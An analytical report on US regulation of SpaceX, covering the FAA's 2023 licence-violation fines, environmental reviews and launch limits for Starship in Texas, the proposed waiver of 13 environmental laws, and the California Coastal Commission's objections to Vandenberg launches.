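On 17 September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed another $633,009 in penalties for three alleged violations during two launches in the summer of 2023. In both cases SpaceX had asked to change its licence, learned a few days before the launch that the FAA would not approve the change in time, and made the change anyway.

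The first launch carried PSN Satria, an Indonesian communications satellite, on a Falcon 9 from Cape Canaveral on 18 June 2023. SpaceX's licence included a communications plan, which said where the launch team would sit and when each part of the team would confirm that it was ready. On 2 May SpaceX asked to move its control room to another building, Hangar X, and to drop the readiness poll two hours before liftoff. The FAA told SpaceX on 15 June that it would not approve the new plan before the launch, and on 16 June that it would not change the licence in time. SpaceX used Hangar X and skipped the poll, and the FAA proposed a fine of $175,000 for each.

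The second launch, on 28 July, was a Falcon Heavy carrying the Jupiter 3 communications satellite from NASA's Kennedy Space Center. SpaceX had built a new propellant farm to store the rocket's kerosene fuel. Its licence allowed it to use only the facilities on a 2015 site plan, which shows where explosive materials are to help keep them a safe distance from people. SpaceX asked for permission to use the new farm on 19 July. The FAA refused on 26 July, and SpaceX fuelled the rocket from the farm two days later. The FAA listed four regulations that SpaceX appeared to have broken, but proposed a single maximum penalty of $283,009.

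The FAA could perhaps have asked for more, almost $1.7 million in total, if it had treated each of the six regulations cited in the two notices as a separate violation and sought the maximum for each. But the four regulations in the July case all concern the same use of the same fuel tanks, so counting them as one violation was reasonable.

### SpaceX's defence

SpaceX defended itself in a letter to the congressional committees that oversee the FAA. It said it had told the FAA about every change in advance, that none of the changes made the launches less safe, and that the FAA had not stopped it. Its answer to each alleged violation was somewhat different.

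SpaceX said that moving the control room to Hangar X did not need approval, and that three days before the launch it had sent a second request covering only that move. The FAA approved the change on 20 August, 110 days after the first request, without asking for more information, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*. SpaceX called the revision "minor" (Space Explored, 2024) and thought the FAA had had plenty of time.

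SpaceX argued that no regulation requires a readiness poll two hours before launch and that it held one later in the countdown, before loading propellant. Both points may be true, but they don't rebut the charge, because SpaceX had promised a poll at two hours in its own communications plan, and the FAA cited a regulation that requires a company to follow its launch plans. If a company could drop any promise that the regulations do not separately require, much of what it tells the FAA to get a licence would not be binding.

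SpaceX's case on the propellant farm was stronger. It said that the military's range safety officials had approved the new farm. It also pointed out that on 20 August 2023 the FAA gave it a waiver to use the same farm for Crew-7, which took astronauts to the space station for NASA six days later. According to *SpaceX blasts proposed FAA fines in complaint letter to Congress*, the FAA wrote in that waiver that the farm "would not jeopardize public health and safety". If so, the farm was very probably safe in July as well.

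The waiver does not excuse the July launch, because a licensed company is supposed to wait until the FAA has checked. But of all these cases, it comes closest to showing that a government customer influenced the FAA. The FAA would not approve the farm in time for a commercial satellite, but approved it about three weeks later for NASA's astronauts. NASA's needs may have moved the request up the queue. It is equally possible that the FAA simply finished its review, since it had had only a week to study the farm when it refused in July. There is no public evidence that NASA asked the FAA to hurry.

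SpaceX's claim that the FAA did not stop it is weaker. SpaceX says it received a letter with instructions to stand down during the July countdown. A SpaceX employee then had what sounds like a tense phone call with an FAA official, who apparently did not insist on stopping the launch. The FAA declined to comment on the case, so only SpaceX's version of the call is public. If that version is accurate, the FAA could have issued an emergency order, but it would have struggled to justify one over a fuel tank that turned out to be safe. SpaceX also already had a written refusal, which the FAA did not need to repeat.

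### Slow reviews and a dispute over motives

SpaceX also complained on X that the FAA's commercial space office, AST, "lacks the resources to timely review licensing materials" (Patton, 2024, *SpaceX Responds to Proposed FAA Fine*). The FAA told Payload that its 150 staff take an average of 151 days to reach an initial decision on a licence, against a legal limit of 180 days. Tom Marotta, a former FAA employee who runs a spaceport company, agreed that decisions should come sooner, whether or not they favour the company.

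The FAA was therefore slow by the standards of a company that launches every few days, but not by its own. SpaceX requested approval for the control room change 47 days before launch and for the new propellant farm nine days before launch. Even a much better staffed office might have needed more than nine days to review a new propellant farm.

Musk saw the fines as political, calling them "More lawfare", and promised that SpaceX would sue the FAA (Einhorn, 2024, *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for ‘regulatory overreach’*). There is no public sign that it did. A lawsuit would have been premature, because the FAA had only proposed the fines and SpaceX could still contest them within the agency. A person familiar with the regulations told Payload that the company might get the fines lifted just by making its case there.

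The FAA announced the fines more than a year after the launches and seven weeks before a presidential election in which Musk was campaigning for Trump. The timing looked suspicious, but the FAA often takes months or years to build a case for a fine. Both case numbers begin with 2023, which suggests that the FAA opened the cases before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024.

Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, defended the fines at a House hearing a week after the announcement, saying they were the only tool the agency had to make companies comply on safety matters. TweakTown's *SpaceX fires back at US government regulators* reports that SpaceX replied with a letter disputing his statements about the company. Whitaker was wrong about the FAA's legal powers, since it can also suspend a licence or stop a launch. His claim was closer to the truth in practice, because those measures would have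 been far out of proportion to a skipped poll, and the FAA has few options between a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars and grounding the company.

The FAA under Dickson sought no fine for the SN8 launch, which exposed the public to more risk than the law allows, but under Whitaker it sought the maximum fine over a fuel tank that it soon judged safe. It had become readier to fine SpaceX even though NASA and the Pentagon relied on the company far more in 2024 than in early 2021. This suggests that the government's growing dependence on SpaceX had not been steadily softening enforcement. Criticism from Congress over SN8 may have helped make the FAA stricter.

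### What became of the $633,009

Whitaker resigned on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, after pressure from Musk, who was about to take up a role in the new administration. The penalties were still unresolved. Five days earlier, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had called them excessive and unnecessary at the confirmation hearing of Sean Duffy, Trump's choice for Secretary of Transportation, according to Newsday. Skift reports that Cruz asked Duffy to commit to reviewing the fines and to "curtailing bureaucratic overreach" at the FAA's space office. Duffy replied, "I commit to doing a review and working with you".

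Duffy did not promise to drop the fines, and a new secretary may properly review cases he inherits. But he was about to run the department that would decide them, and he made his commitment to Senator Cruz, who had already said how he thought they should be decided. SpaceX employs thousands of people in Cruz's state. If anyone pressured the FAA in this case, the public evidence points to Cruz, a politician with a local interest and a dislike of regulation, rather than to NASA or the Pentagon.

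Shortly after Duffy took office, The Hill's *Top Democrat on Commerce panel says Musk’s work with FAA* still described the fines as proposed. As of early December 2026, neither the FAA nor SpaceX appears to have announced that the company paid or settled the fines or that the FAA withdrew them, and Duffy does not appear to have published the result of any review.

The government may have quietly dropped the case, but SpaceX could also have paid without a public announcement, or settled through a compromise order, which would leave no finding of a violation. The FAA does not always announce the end of a case. In September 2025, it proposed a $3.1 million penalty against Boeing over hundreds of safety and production violations. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports that Boeing paid in full in January 2026 and that the public learned of it only that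 September.

Not publishing the outcome does harm, whatever the outcome was. Other launch companies saw the FAA announce the fines but not what followed, so they learned little about the consequences of ignoring a refusal. If the FAA dropped the fines because SpaceX had a good defence, other companies would also benefit from knowing that defence. The FAA could easily fix this by publishing the outcome of every penalty it announces.

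### Whether fines this small can deter SpaceX

Even if SpaceX paid them in full, the fines were very small compared with the price of a launch. The Space Force ordered nine launches for $739 million, or about $82 million each. The current maximum fine of $299,772 is less than 0.4 per cent of that price, and the total of $633,009 is less than 0.8 per cent. The maximum fine is about 0.43 per cent of SpaceX's 2024 list price for an ordinary commercial Falcon 9 launch, which was about $70 million.

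SpaceX gained time by breaking its licence, so a fine deters only if it exceeds what the avoided delay would have cost the company. That cost is a better comparison for the fine than the price of a launch, which SpaceX would have earned later anyway.

The 2023 fines can be roughly compared with the cost of delaying the launches. The FAA issued its waiver for the propellant farm 23 days after the July launch, so the $283,009 fine comes to about $12,300 for each day SpaceX would have waited. The FAA approved the control room move 63 days after the June launch, so that $175,000 fine comes to less than $2,800 a day. Holding a rocket, a launch pad and a customer's satellite for an extra day almost certainly costs more than either figure.

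These calculations rely on hindsight, because SpaceX did not know when the FAA would give its approval. It may also have had other options, such as using its old control room. The fine for the skipped poll was probably large enough to be a deterrent, since holding the poll would have taken only a few minutes. Fines of this size can deter carelessness but are too small to make a company wait weeks for an approval.

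A day's delay to the whole business would cost SpaceX much more than the maximum fine. Its launch business took in roughly $4.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). That is about $11 million a day, so it takes in the equivalent of the maximum fine in less than 40 minutes. Grounding all its rockets for a day would only postpone most of this revenue, but customers would have to wait and SpaceX would still have to pay its staff.

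A halt to Starship testing would be expensive too. SpaceX spent $930 million developing the rocket in the first quarter of 2026, according to Moneywise, or about $10 million a day. Engineers can do other work while a prototype waits, but if a halt wasted even a tenth of that money, it would cost about $1 million a day, more than three times the maximum fine. The programme was smaller in early 2021, so the SN8 pause must have cost less per day, but five days of delay may well have cost SpaceX more than the fine critics wanted.

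Raising the maximum fine would help, but only Congress can do that, and the maximum would have to rise almost fortyfold to equal one day of SpaceX's launch revenue. A fine that large could ruin a small launch company, so Congress would probably have to link the fine to a company's revenue or to the time it saved by breaking the rule.

The FAA therefore has more influence over SpaceX through its decisions on when the company may fly than through fines. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), warns that slow or missing FAA approvals could delay launches, disappoint customers and leave expensive equipment idle. It also says that FAA rules did not yet allow Starship to return from space to its launch site. SpaceX would need a waiver to do that, and the FAA could again refuse one.

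## Environmental review of the Texas launch site

The FAA uses environmental review to limit how many times a year SpaceX may launch Starship from Boca Chica, Texas. It raised the limit from five launches to 25 in May 2025, and in late 2026 it was considering 456. If the government's dependence on SpaceX influenced these decisions, it made licensing more permissive.

### How NEPA reaches a private launch site

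NEPA applies to federal agencies, not private companies. SpaceX runs Boca Chica for its own use, so NEPA applies there through the launch licence. The FAA must review the environmental effects before it grants the licence and again when SpaceX asks to change it, for example to launch more often or fly a new route.

The lightest level of review is a categorical exclusion, which covers actions that an agency has listed in advance as harmless enough to need no study (DeMarchi, 2025). For many other projects, the agency writes an environmental assessment to find out whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, which compares the project with reasonable alternatives and describes any unavoidable harm. In 2023 Congress capped most assessments at 75 pages and most impact statements at 150.

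An agency can also attach conditions that reduce the harm until it is no longer significant, then issue a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact instead of preparing the full statement. This is lawful and often sensible, because the company has to reduce the harm instead of merely describing it. But an agency in a hurry can also use it to avoid the longer study, since people can reasonably disagree about what counts as significant.

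A customer's needs should not affect that judgement. NASA's Moon programme may be a good reason to build Starship, but it doesn't reduce the rocket's noise for birds nesting beside the pad.

### The 2022 assessment

The FAA prepared a full environmental impact statement for Boca Chica in 2014, when SpaceX planned to launch the Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy there. SpaceX later switched the site to Starship, a far larger rocket. The FAA wrote only an environmental assessment for Starship, and in June 2022 it issued a mitigated finding of no significant impact. The assessment covered up to five orbital launches a year. SpaceX had to take more than 75 measures to limit the harm, such as paying for wildlife monitoring and giving more notice before closing the road to the public beach.

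A stricter regulator could have asked for another full environmental impact statement, given the size of the rocket and the wildlife refuge around the site. NASA had chosen Starship as its lunar lander 14 months earlier, so it had an interest in a quick approval, but there is no public record of NASA asking for the lighter review.

### The April 2023 flight

Starship made its first flight with its booster on 20 April 2023. The booster's engines tore apart the concrete launch pad, which had no trench or water system to absorb the blast. The launch threw "sand, soil, chunks of metal and concrete" up to 10 kilometres away, according to comments that DarkSky International, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and American Bird Conservancy (2026) later filed with the FAA. The rocket lost control, and its self-destruct system took much longer than intended to break it up. It exploded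 about four minutes after liftoff, and nobody was hurt.

The FAA grounded Starship until SpaceX completed a mishap investigation. In September 2023 the FAA accepted SpaceX's report, which listed 63 corrective actions. SpaceX had to strengthen the pad, test the self-destruct system more thoroughly, and redesign parts of the rocket to prevent leaks and fires. It completed 57 of the actions before the second flight, and the other six concerned later flights.

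After accepting the report, the FAA took another two months to approve Starship's second flight, partly because the US Fish and Wildlife Service had to review a new water system for the pad. Starship flew again on 18 November, almost seven months after the first attempt.

NASA had good reason to want Starship flying again sooner. In June 2023 one of its senior officials warned publicly that Starship's problems would probably delay the Moon landing. The FAA did not cite NASA's schedule as a reason for accepting the report or approving the flight, and it kept the rocket grounded for months after the warning. On safety, at least, there is little sign here that the FAA rushed to help NASA.

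The FAA was more accommodating about the environmental review. Although the flight had spread debris widely near a wildlife refuge, the agency wrote a shorter re-evaluation instead of beginning a full environmental impact statement, and concluded that its 2022 finding still stood.

### The lawsuit

Conservation groups sued the FAA on 1 May 2023, 11 days after the flight. The plaintiffs included the Center for Biological Diversity, the American Bird Conservancy and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). They argued that the FAA had violated NEPA by licensing Starship without a full impact statement. SpaceX joined the case on the FAA's side.

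A federal judge ruled for the FAA and SpaceX on 15 September 2025. He found that parts of the FAA's analysis could have been better but fell "within a broad zone of reasonableness", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2025). He accepted the agency's conclusions on light, noise and public access to the refuge.

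A Supreme Court decision from four months earlier is a good explanation for the judge's deference to the FAA. In that case, about a railway in Utah, the Court told lower courts to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s FAA Approval of Starbase Upheld in Environmental Suit* (2025) describes the SpaceX ruling as an example of that restraint. The judge would probably have deferred to the FAA just as much if it had licensed a much less important company.

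The FAA's victory is only weak evidence that it chose the right level of review. The judge had to decide whether the agency's choice was reasonable, and requiring a full environmental impact statement could have been equally reasonable. The ruling also does not establish why the FAA preferred the shorter review.

There is no clear sign of an appeal. The Climate Litigation Database's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration* lists the ruling first among the filings.

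### Water from the launch pad

SpaceX repaired the pad with a steel plate that sprays a large volume of water under the rocket at launch. This protects the concrete, but some of the water runs off into nearby wetlands. The Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge industrial wastewater, and SpaceX began using the system without the right one.

In 2024, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality fined SpaceX $3,750, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled its own case against the company for a penalty of $148,378.

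SpaceX said it used drinking water and the discharge did no harm. It also said it had asked both regulators whether to stop using the system, and they had told it that it could continue. If so, the regulators were fairly lenient in letting SpaceX keep operating without the permit it needed. They may also have judged the risk to be low, and a launch without the water would probably have done more damage to the surroundings.

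SpaceX called the fines a dispute over paperwork and said it had settled to focus on its commitments to the US government and other customers. But there is no public sign that NASA or the Pentagon asked either regulator for leniency. The two penalties totaled about $152,000, too little to have delayed anything NASA wanted.

SpaceX also complained that the FAA had put off its expected decision on Starship's fifth flight until late November 2024. The FAA wanted more environmental review, partly because the returning booster's sonic boom would reach a larger area than the agency had previously studied. The FAA approved the flight on 12 October, about six weeks earlier than forecast. SpaceX's public complaints may have sped up the approval, but agencies sometimes finish a review early without outside pressure.

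### From five launches a year to 456

In July 2024, while Joe Biden was president, the FAA published its first draft assessment of SpaceX's request to increase launches to 25 a year. It issued a revised draft that November and approved the increase in the spring of 2025, under Trump. Musk had a role in the new administration by then, but his political influence can't explain why the FAA began considering the request under Biden.

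This "tiered" assessment built on the 2022 study instead of starting again. The FAA again issued a mitigated finding of no significant impact, even though SpaceX would launch five times as often and had recently lost two Starships over the Caribbean. The FAA's public summary of the decision covers launches, landings and changes to the rocket, but does not mention NASA or the military.

NASA did stand to benefit. A Starship bound for the Moon must refuel in orbit, and estimates range from about ten to nearly twenty tanker flights per landing. At five launches a year, Boca Chica would have needed years to prepare for a single landing, and the FAA could have known this without NASA telling it.

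After the increase, the FAA carried out smaller tiered assessments of new flight paths and landing areas. In one, it concluded that adding launch routes and letting Starship return to Texas "would not significantly impact the quality of the human environment". The weakness of this approach is that each assessment mainly covers what has changed since the last one, so a company can expand a great deal through steps that each seem small.

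NASA took part in one of these reviews, which covered emergency landings in the Pacific and ended in September 2026. The FAA (2026) listed NASA and the Coast Guard as cooperating agencies because of their "special expertise and/or regulatory jurisdiction". This arrangement is normal under NEPA, and NASA has expertise in spacecraft. It is still the clearest evidence that a SpaceX customer had a formal role in a Starship environmental review, though the FAA did not give NASA's need for the rocket as a reason.

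SpaceX's latest request is much larger. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*, reports that the company wants to go from 25 launches a year to 100, and then to 456 within several years. In the second phase it would launch only from Monday to Friday, an average of nearly two launches every weekday. There would also be 912 landings a year, and if they kept to the same days, an average weekday would have more than five launches or landings. The FAA is assuming for its study that half of them will happen between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

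This time the FAA is preparing a full impact statement. Its *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published on 14 October, lists noise, air quality, wildlife, wetlands and children's health among the subjects the FAA will study. The FAA has also begun consulting wildlife agencies about endangered species. It moved the public meetings online in November and extended the comment period to 7 December 2026.

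According to the notice, the purpose of the expansion is to support the "evolving needs of the Starship program and broader space exploration objectives". That description of SpaceX's proposal mentions neither NASA nor the military. NASA's Moon landings may be among the "exploration objectives", but they could hardly need 456 launches a year. SpaceX wants most of that capacity for its own plans, such as Starlink and computing in orbit.

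The FAA has narrowed its study to two options, allowing the full expansion or leaving the licence as it is. It rejected other sites because Boca Chica already has the necessary equipment, and it does not list an intermediate number of launches, such as 200 a year. The first phase will provide some information about 100 launches, but the public would learn more if the FAA compared the harm at several launch limits.

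### The proposal to waive 13 laws

The FAA may not have to finish studies like this one if it adopts its July 2026 proposal to waive 13 federal laws for launch licences. The laws include NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act, the Noise Control Act and laws that protect historic places, fisheries and marine mammals.

The proposal follows Executive Order 14335, which Trump signed on 13 August 2025. In it, Trump directed the Secretary of Transportation to "use all available authorities to eliminate or expedite" environmental reviews for launch licences (quoted in Central Florida Public Media, *FAA wants to let commercial space industry skirt 13 environmental laws*, 2026). Duffy was running both the Department of Transportation and NASA when he received the order.

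The FAA bases the waiver on the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. One clause lets the secretary decide, by regulation, that "a requirement of a law of the United States" will not be a requirement for a licence. The secretary must first consult the agency responsible for that law and decide that the requirement "is not necessary to protect the public health and safety", property, national security or foreign policy.

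According to Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go* (2026), the change would add a section to the FAA's regulations listing the 13 laws. The existing duty to comply with NEPA before issuing a licence would then apply "except as provided" in that section. The waiver would cover launch sites, reentry sites, experimental permits, and licences for rockets and spacecraft.

The FAA's main reason is speed. The agency authorised a record 204 commercial space operations in fiscal year 2025 and expects almost 4,300 over the next decade, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches* (2026). Reviews that were manageable for a few dozen launches a year could become a serious bottleneck. The FAA also argues that launch licensing should undergo a change like the Supreme Court's recent "course correction" on NEPA. The agency says in its announcement,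 *LIFTOFF* (2026), that it would keep any requirement needed for safety, national security or foreign policy.

The government cited national security as a reason for this change. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) describes the change's goals as economic growth, "furthering national security and accomplishing other federal space objectives". When Trump signed the order, the White House had said it was imperative that "cutting-edge defense systems are pioneered in America rather than by our adversaries", according to *Trump Issues Executive Order on Commercial Space* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2025).

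These passages show that the government wanted a strong American space industry partly for military reasons, but not that it relaxed the rules because the Pentagon could not replace SpaceX. A government with five equally good launch suppliers could have made the same argument.

### The legal objections

Earthjustice published the comments that the three conservation groups filed against the proposal on 31 August 2026. California filed its own the same day, separately from its dispute over SpaceX's launches at Vandenberg. The two sets of comments share many arguments.

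Both say that the 1984 Act lets the FAA waive particular requirements, not whole laws. The text refers to "a requirement of a law", but the FAA wants to remove every requirement of 13 laws at once. The conservation groups also quote Representative Harold Volkmer, an author of the bill, who told the House that the secretary could waive "specific requirements on an individual basis". They add that no one had used the clause so broadly in more than 40 years, and that the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims such a large power.

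The California Attorney General's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) goes further and argues that the FAA can waive a requirement only for a single identified licence. This is less convincing, because the clause lets the secretary act "by regulation", and regulations normally apply to everyone. The Act also has a separate provision for waiving a requirement for an individual applicant, which would have little purpose if both powers covered only one licence. Volkmer may have been describing that other provision.

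The FAA's harder problem is that before it can waive a requirement, the Act requires a finding that the requirement is unnecessary to protect health, safety and property. According to Adams and Reese, the FAA has so far concluded only that the laws "may not be necessary in some or all licensing circumstances". It also asked the public for data on how the 13 laws had reduced environmental harm. That question is useful, but the Act requires the secretary to show that a protection is unnecessary and doesn't require opponents to prove that it works.

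This will be difficult to show for every rocket and site. California points out that the waiver would apply to rockets not yet invented, at any launch rate or location. The Clean Air Act and the Noise Control Act exist largely to protect people's health. A court might accept that some of their requirements add nothing to a launch review, but the FAA would need to explain which ones and why.

The FAA published the proposal before it had finished consulting the other agencies, and said it would finish before the final rule. It also decided that the proposal qualified for a categorical exclusion, so it would not have to study the effects of dropping NEPA review in detail. The conservation groups call this absurd, because the FAA's own procedures require at least an assessment for a licence to fly from an existing site. They have a point, since it is hard to see how ending the review for every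 licence could matter less than granting one licence.

California also disputes the need for the waiver. It has hosted more than 2,000 launches, and it says in its comments that the 13 laws have not stopped or obstructed any of its spaceports. When the Air Force approved more Falcon launches from Vandenberg in 2025, its environmental review produced 17 pages of measures to reduce harm. The laws may still have delayed some launches, and delay is the FAA's main complaint.

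The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, supports ending NEPA reviews for launches but objects to waiving so many laws uniformly without assessing the risks (Scherer, 2026, *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*). The FAA could more easily defend a narrower rule, with evidence for each requirement it wanted to remove.

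The proposal had drawn more than 10,000 comments by 7 August, according to the FAA (2026). The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, and its October notice for Boca Chica still follows NEPA and several of the other laws it wants to waive. If the rule takes effect before the FAA finishes that impact statement, the agency could try to approve SpaceX's expansion without it.

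### One company or a whole industry

The waiver would apply to every launch company, and the industry's main trade association, the Commercial Space Federation (2026), "strongly supports" the proposal. The administration has been cutting environmental review in other industries too. Inman and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear reactors, has proposed to limit its own NEPA reviews. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes a similar effort at the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites. A general dislike of environmental review is therefore a better explanation for the waiver than a special favour to SpaceX.

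The timing also makes it less likely that the order was a personal favour to Musk. Trump signed it only ten weeks after threatening to cancel Musk's government contracts.

SpaceX would still gain more than anyone else. It carries out the great majority of US launches and is asking for 456 a year at a single site. Musk also campaigned for looser rules. ProPublica reports that he "helped lead the charge" against the FAA's current launch rules, though other companies had also complained that the agency was slow and gave too little guidance.

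SpaceX's private launch site could give it another advantage. The FAA acknowledges that many launches take place on land belonging to NASA or the Air Force, which would have to do their own NEPA reviews even if the FAA stopped. It argues that a waiver for launch licences alone "would merely shift the responsibility" to them, so its proposal also covers leases of federal land. The lease waiver would help SpaceX's rivals, most of which launch their large rockets from federal sites in Florida and California. But California argues that the FAA has no power to waive laws for leases. If a court struck down the lease waiver and kept the rest, companies with private launch sites would get the most relief, and SpaceX has the largest such site.

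SpaceX also plans a second private site, in Vermilion Parish, Louisiana. Earthjustice's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches* puts the cost at $100 billion and says the site could handle thousands of launches a year. It would occupy coastal marsh that protects people inland from storm surges. The waiver would let the FAA license the site without studying the loss of that marsh. SpaceX would probably still need an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill wetlands, which could require its own NEPA review.

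## California's objection to launches from Vandenberg

SpaceX asked for permission to launch Starship from Texas in its own name, but at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, the military took SpaceX's expansion plans to the state's coastal regulator and presented them as a federal project. The regulator objected twice, and both times the military used a federal agency's legal power to go ahead anyway. Of all SpaceX's disputes, this one shows most directly how a government customer can shield its supplier from another regulator.

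### Federal consistency review

Congress passed the Coastal Zone Management Act in 1972 to give states a say in federal decisions that affect their coasts. Once the federal government has approved a state's coastal programme, federal agencies must follow the programme's binding policies as far as the law allows. The California Coastal Commission, whose members the governor and legislators appoint, reviews federal projects on the state's behalf.

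The Commission's power depends on whose project it is. A private developer on the coast normally needs the Commission's permit. If a private project needs a federal licence, the developer may also have to certify that the project fits the state's policies. A state objection then blocks the licence unless the US Secretary of Commerce overrules the objection.

A federal agency needs no state permit for its own projects. Instead, it sends the California Coastal Commission a "consistency determination", its own finding that the project fits the state's policies. The Commission can agree, agree with conditions or object, and if it misses the deadline, the law presumes that it agreed. The Commission's *Staff Report* (2025) describes what happens after an objection. The two sides should try to settle their differences within a 90-day period and can ask for mediation. After that, the agency may proceed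 if another law prevents it from complying fully, or if it still concludes that its project is consistent. It only has to notify the state before it starts.

The regulations define a federal agency activity as a function performed "by or on behalf of a Federal agency" in carrying out its legal duties. Issuing a federal licence to a private applicant does not count as such an activity. SpaceX is not a federal agency, so the dispute was about whether it launched its rockets on behalf of one.

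### From six launches a year to 100

In March 2024 the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, asked the Commission to agree to 36 Falcon 9 launches a year from Vandenberg, up from six. In August the Commission agreed, subject to seven conditions, and the Air Force accepted them all. Among other things, the Air Force had to monitor wildlife, try to reduce sonic booms and limit night lighting. SpaceX had to pay for each pound of debris it could not recover from the sea.

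Two months later the Air Force wanted 50 launches. The Commission's staff recommended agreeing, but the commissioners voted 6–4 against it on 10 October 2024. Their official reason was that the Air Force had not supplied enough information about the effects on the coast. The Air Force went ahead, and SpaceX launched 46 times from the base that year, according to Noozhawk (2025).

In June 2025 the Air Force asked for 100 launches a year, 95 by the Falcon 9 and five by the larger Falcon Heavy. This time it did not clearly commit to four of the seven earlier conditions, including those on wildlife and sonic booms. Researchers measuring the booms had also cut back their work. Their early results had been fairly good for SpaceX, since some booms were weaker and affected a smaller area than expected, so more data might have helped the Air Force's case.

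The Commission's staff asked for an update on the sonic boom measures. The Air Force promised one for a meeting on 26 August, 12 days after the Commission's hearing and one day before its deadline to respond. The commissioners voted 9–0 to object again. Commissioner Linda Escalante told the Santa Barbara Independent that the booms' effects on people, wildlife and property were "extremely concerning".

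The Air Force authorised the increase in October 2025. SpaceX made more than 60 launches from Vandenberg that year, although the Commission had agreed to only 36.

### The military's argument

The Air Force argued that every SpaceX launch from the base was federal activity. It no longer operates its own rockets, so it relies on commercial companies to put military satellites into orbit. It also said that the armed forces and many civilian agencies use Starlink, and that each Starlink launch adds capacity the government needs.

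SpaceX made a similar case in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), which began its lawsuit against the Commission. It argued that rockets are reliable and affordable for the government only if their makers also succeed commercially. It added that it must share data from every launch with the government, whatever the rocket carries, and that the government pays for this.

The Commission replied that most of the launches carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites. Its staff counted about 132 SpaceX launches from Vandenberg between 2018 and July 2025, of which fewer than about 30, or less than 23 per cent, carried US government payloads. A Space Force colonel at the base put the share carrying Defense Department payloads at about 25 per cent, according to ArcaMax.

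The staff accepted that SpaceX was very valuable to the government, but thought that benefiting an agency was different from acting on its behalf. Someone acting on another's behalf is normally under that person's control, and that person answers for the results. SpaceX decides when to launch its own satellites, insures its launches and bears the cost if they fail. It also applies for its own FAA licences and local air pollution permits. The staff saw no reason to treat a launch as SpaceX's activity for FAA licensing but as the Air Force's in the Commission's review.

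### Whether a supplier's private work is public business

The military has an interest in SpaceX's private launches. Frequent flights spread the cost of factories and launch pads and reveal faults before an expensive spy satellite is on board. But the government benefits in the same way when any of its suppliers does well. Boeing's airliner business helps support a company that builds military aircraft, yet the Commission's staff found no sign that the Defense Department had joined Boeing's applications to expand its sites. If a customer's interest in a healthy supplier were enough to exempt the supplier from state permits, a large defence contractor could avoid them for almost anything.

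The military's need for launches also does not explain why SpaceX needed 100 a year. SpaceX has until 2033 to fly its 28 missions under the Space Force's April 2025 award, an average of about 3.5 launches a year even if all of them flew from Vandenberg. Other government missions add to the total, but most of the increase was for Starlink. The Pentagon's use of Starlink is a better argument for those launches than a general interest in SpaceX's finances, but buying internet service does not usually make a customer responsible for building the network.

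The Air Force could make a stronger argument from its ownership of the base. It leases the launch pads to SpaceX, and its decision to allow more launches there is arguably a federal activity. Noozhawk's *California Coastal Commission Delays Decision on Plan to Increase SpaceX Launches* reports that Cassidy Teufel, a senior Commission official, conceded that the law gives agencies "quite a bit of leeway" to define their own activities. But the law's definition of a federal activity excludes federal permits for private applicants, and permission to use a leased pad looks like such a permit.

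The Act also allows for real military need, since the Secretary of Commerce can overrule a state's objection to a private project on national security grounds. California could therefore still have been overruled if SpaceX had been treated as a private applicant, but someone other than the customer would have had to decide that the launches were necessary.

The Air Force said it took its position because it relied on commercial launch companies. No such statement has emerged from the disputes over fines or the Texas site, where any influence from NASA or the Pentagon has to be inferred. But according to SpaceX, the military had already treated commercial launches at Vandenberg as federal activity for decades, and the Commission had accepted this for other companies. This treatment would probably have protected SpaceX even if it had been one of five equal suppliers, although SpaceX gained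 the most from it because it launched so often.

The Commission used the only power it had in a consistency review, which was to object. Sierra Club's *Failure to Launch* (2024) described the Air Force as making its request from behind a "federal shield". The phrase fairly describes the legal effect, because the military's involvement meant that the Commission could object to the launches but not stop them.

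### The commissioners' remarks about Musk

The Commission damaged its own position at the October 2024 hearing when its members criticized Elon Musk's political activity. Commissioner Caryl Hart said the concern was with SpaceX, not other launch companies, and that the company's head had "aggressively injected himself into the Presidential race". Gretchen Newsom accused Musk of "spewing and tweeting political falsehoods". Others raised his control of Starlink and his talk of political retribution.

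SpaceX sued five days later, alleging that the Commission had violated the US Constitution by punishing the company for Musk's political speech, and that it had no authority over launches from a military base. SpaceX pointed out that the Commission had recently accepted up to 60 launches a year by another company at Vandenberg. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat and frequent critic of Trump, also sided with Musk (Symon, 2024, *California Coastal Commission Faces Growing Backlash for Denying SpaceX Launches*).

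The comparison with the other company is less damaging than it sounds. Between 2017 and 2021, companies at Vandenberg carried out less than five per cent of their contracted launches on average. Permission for 60 launches may therefore result in very few sonic booms, whereas SpaceX was using almost all of its allowance and asking for more. A commissioner could reasonably have treated SpaceX differently for that reason, but Hart talked about Musk's politics instead.

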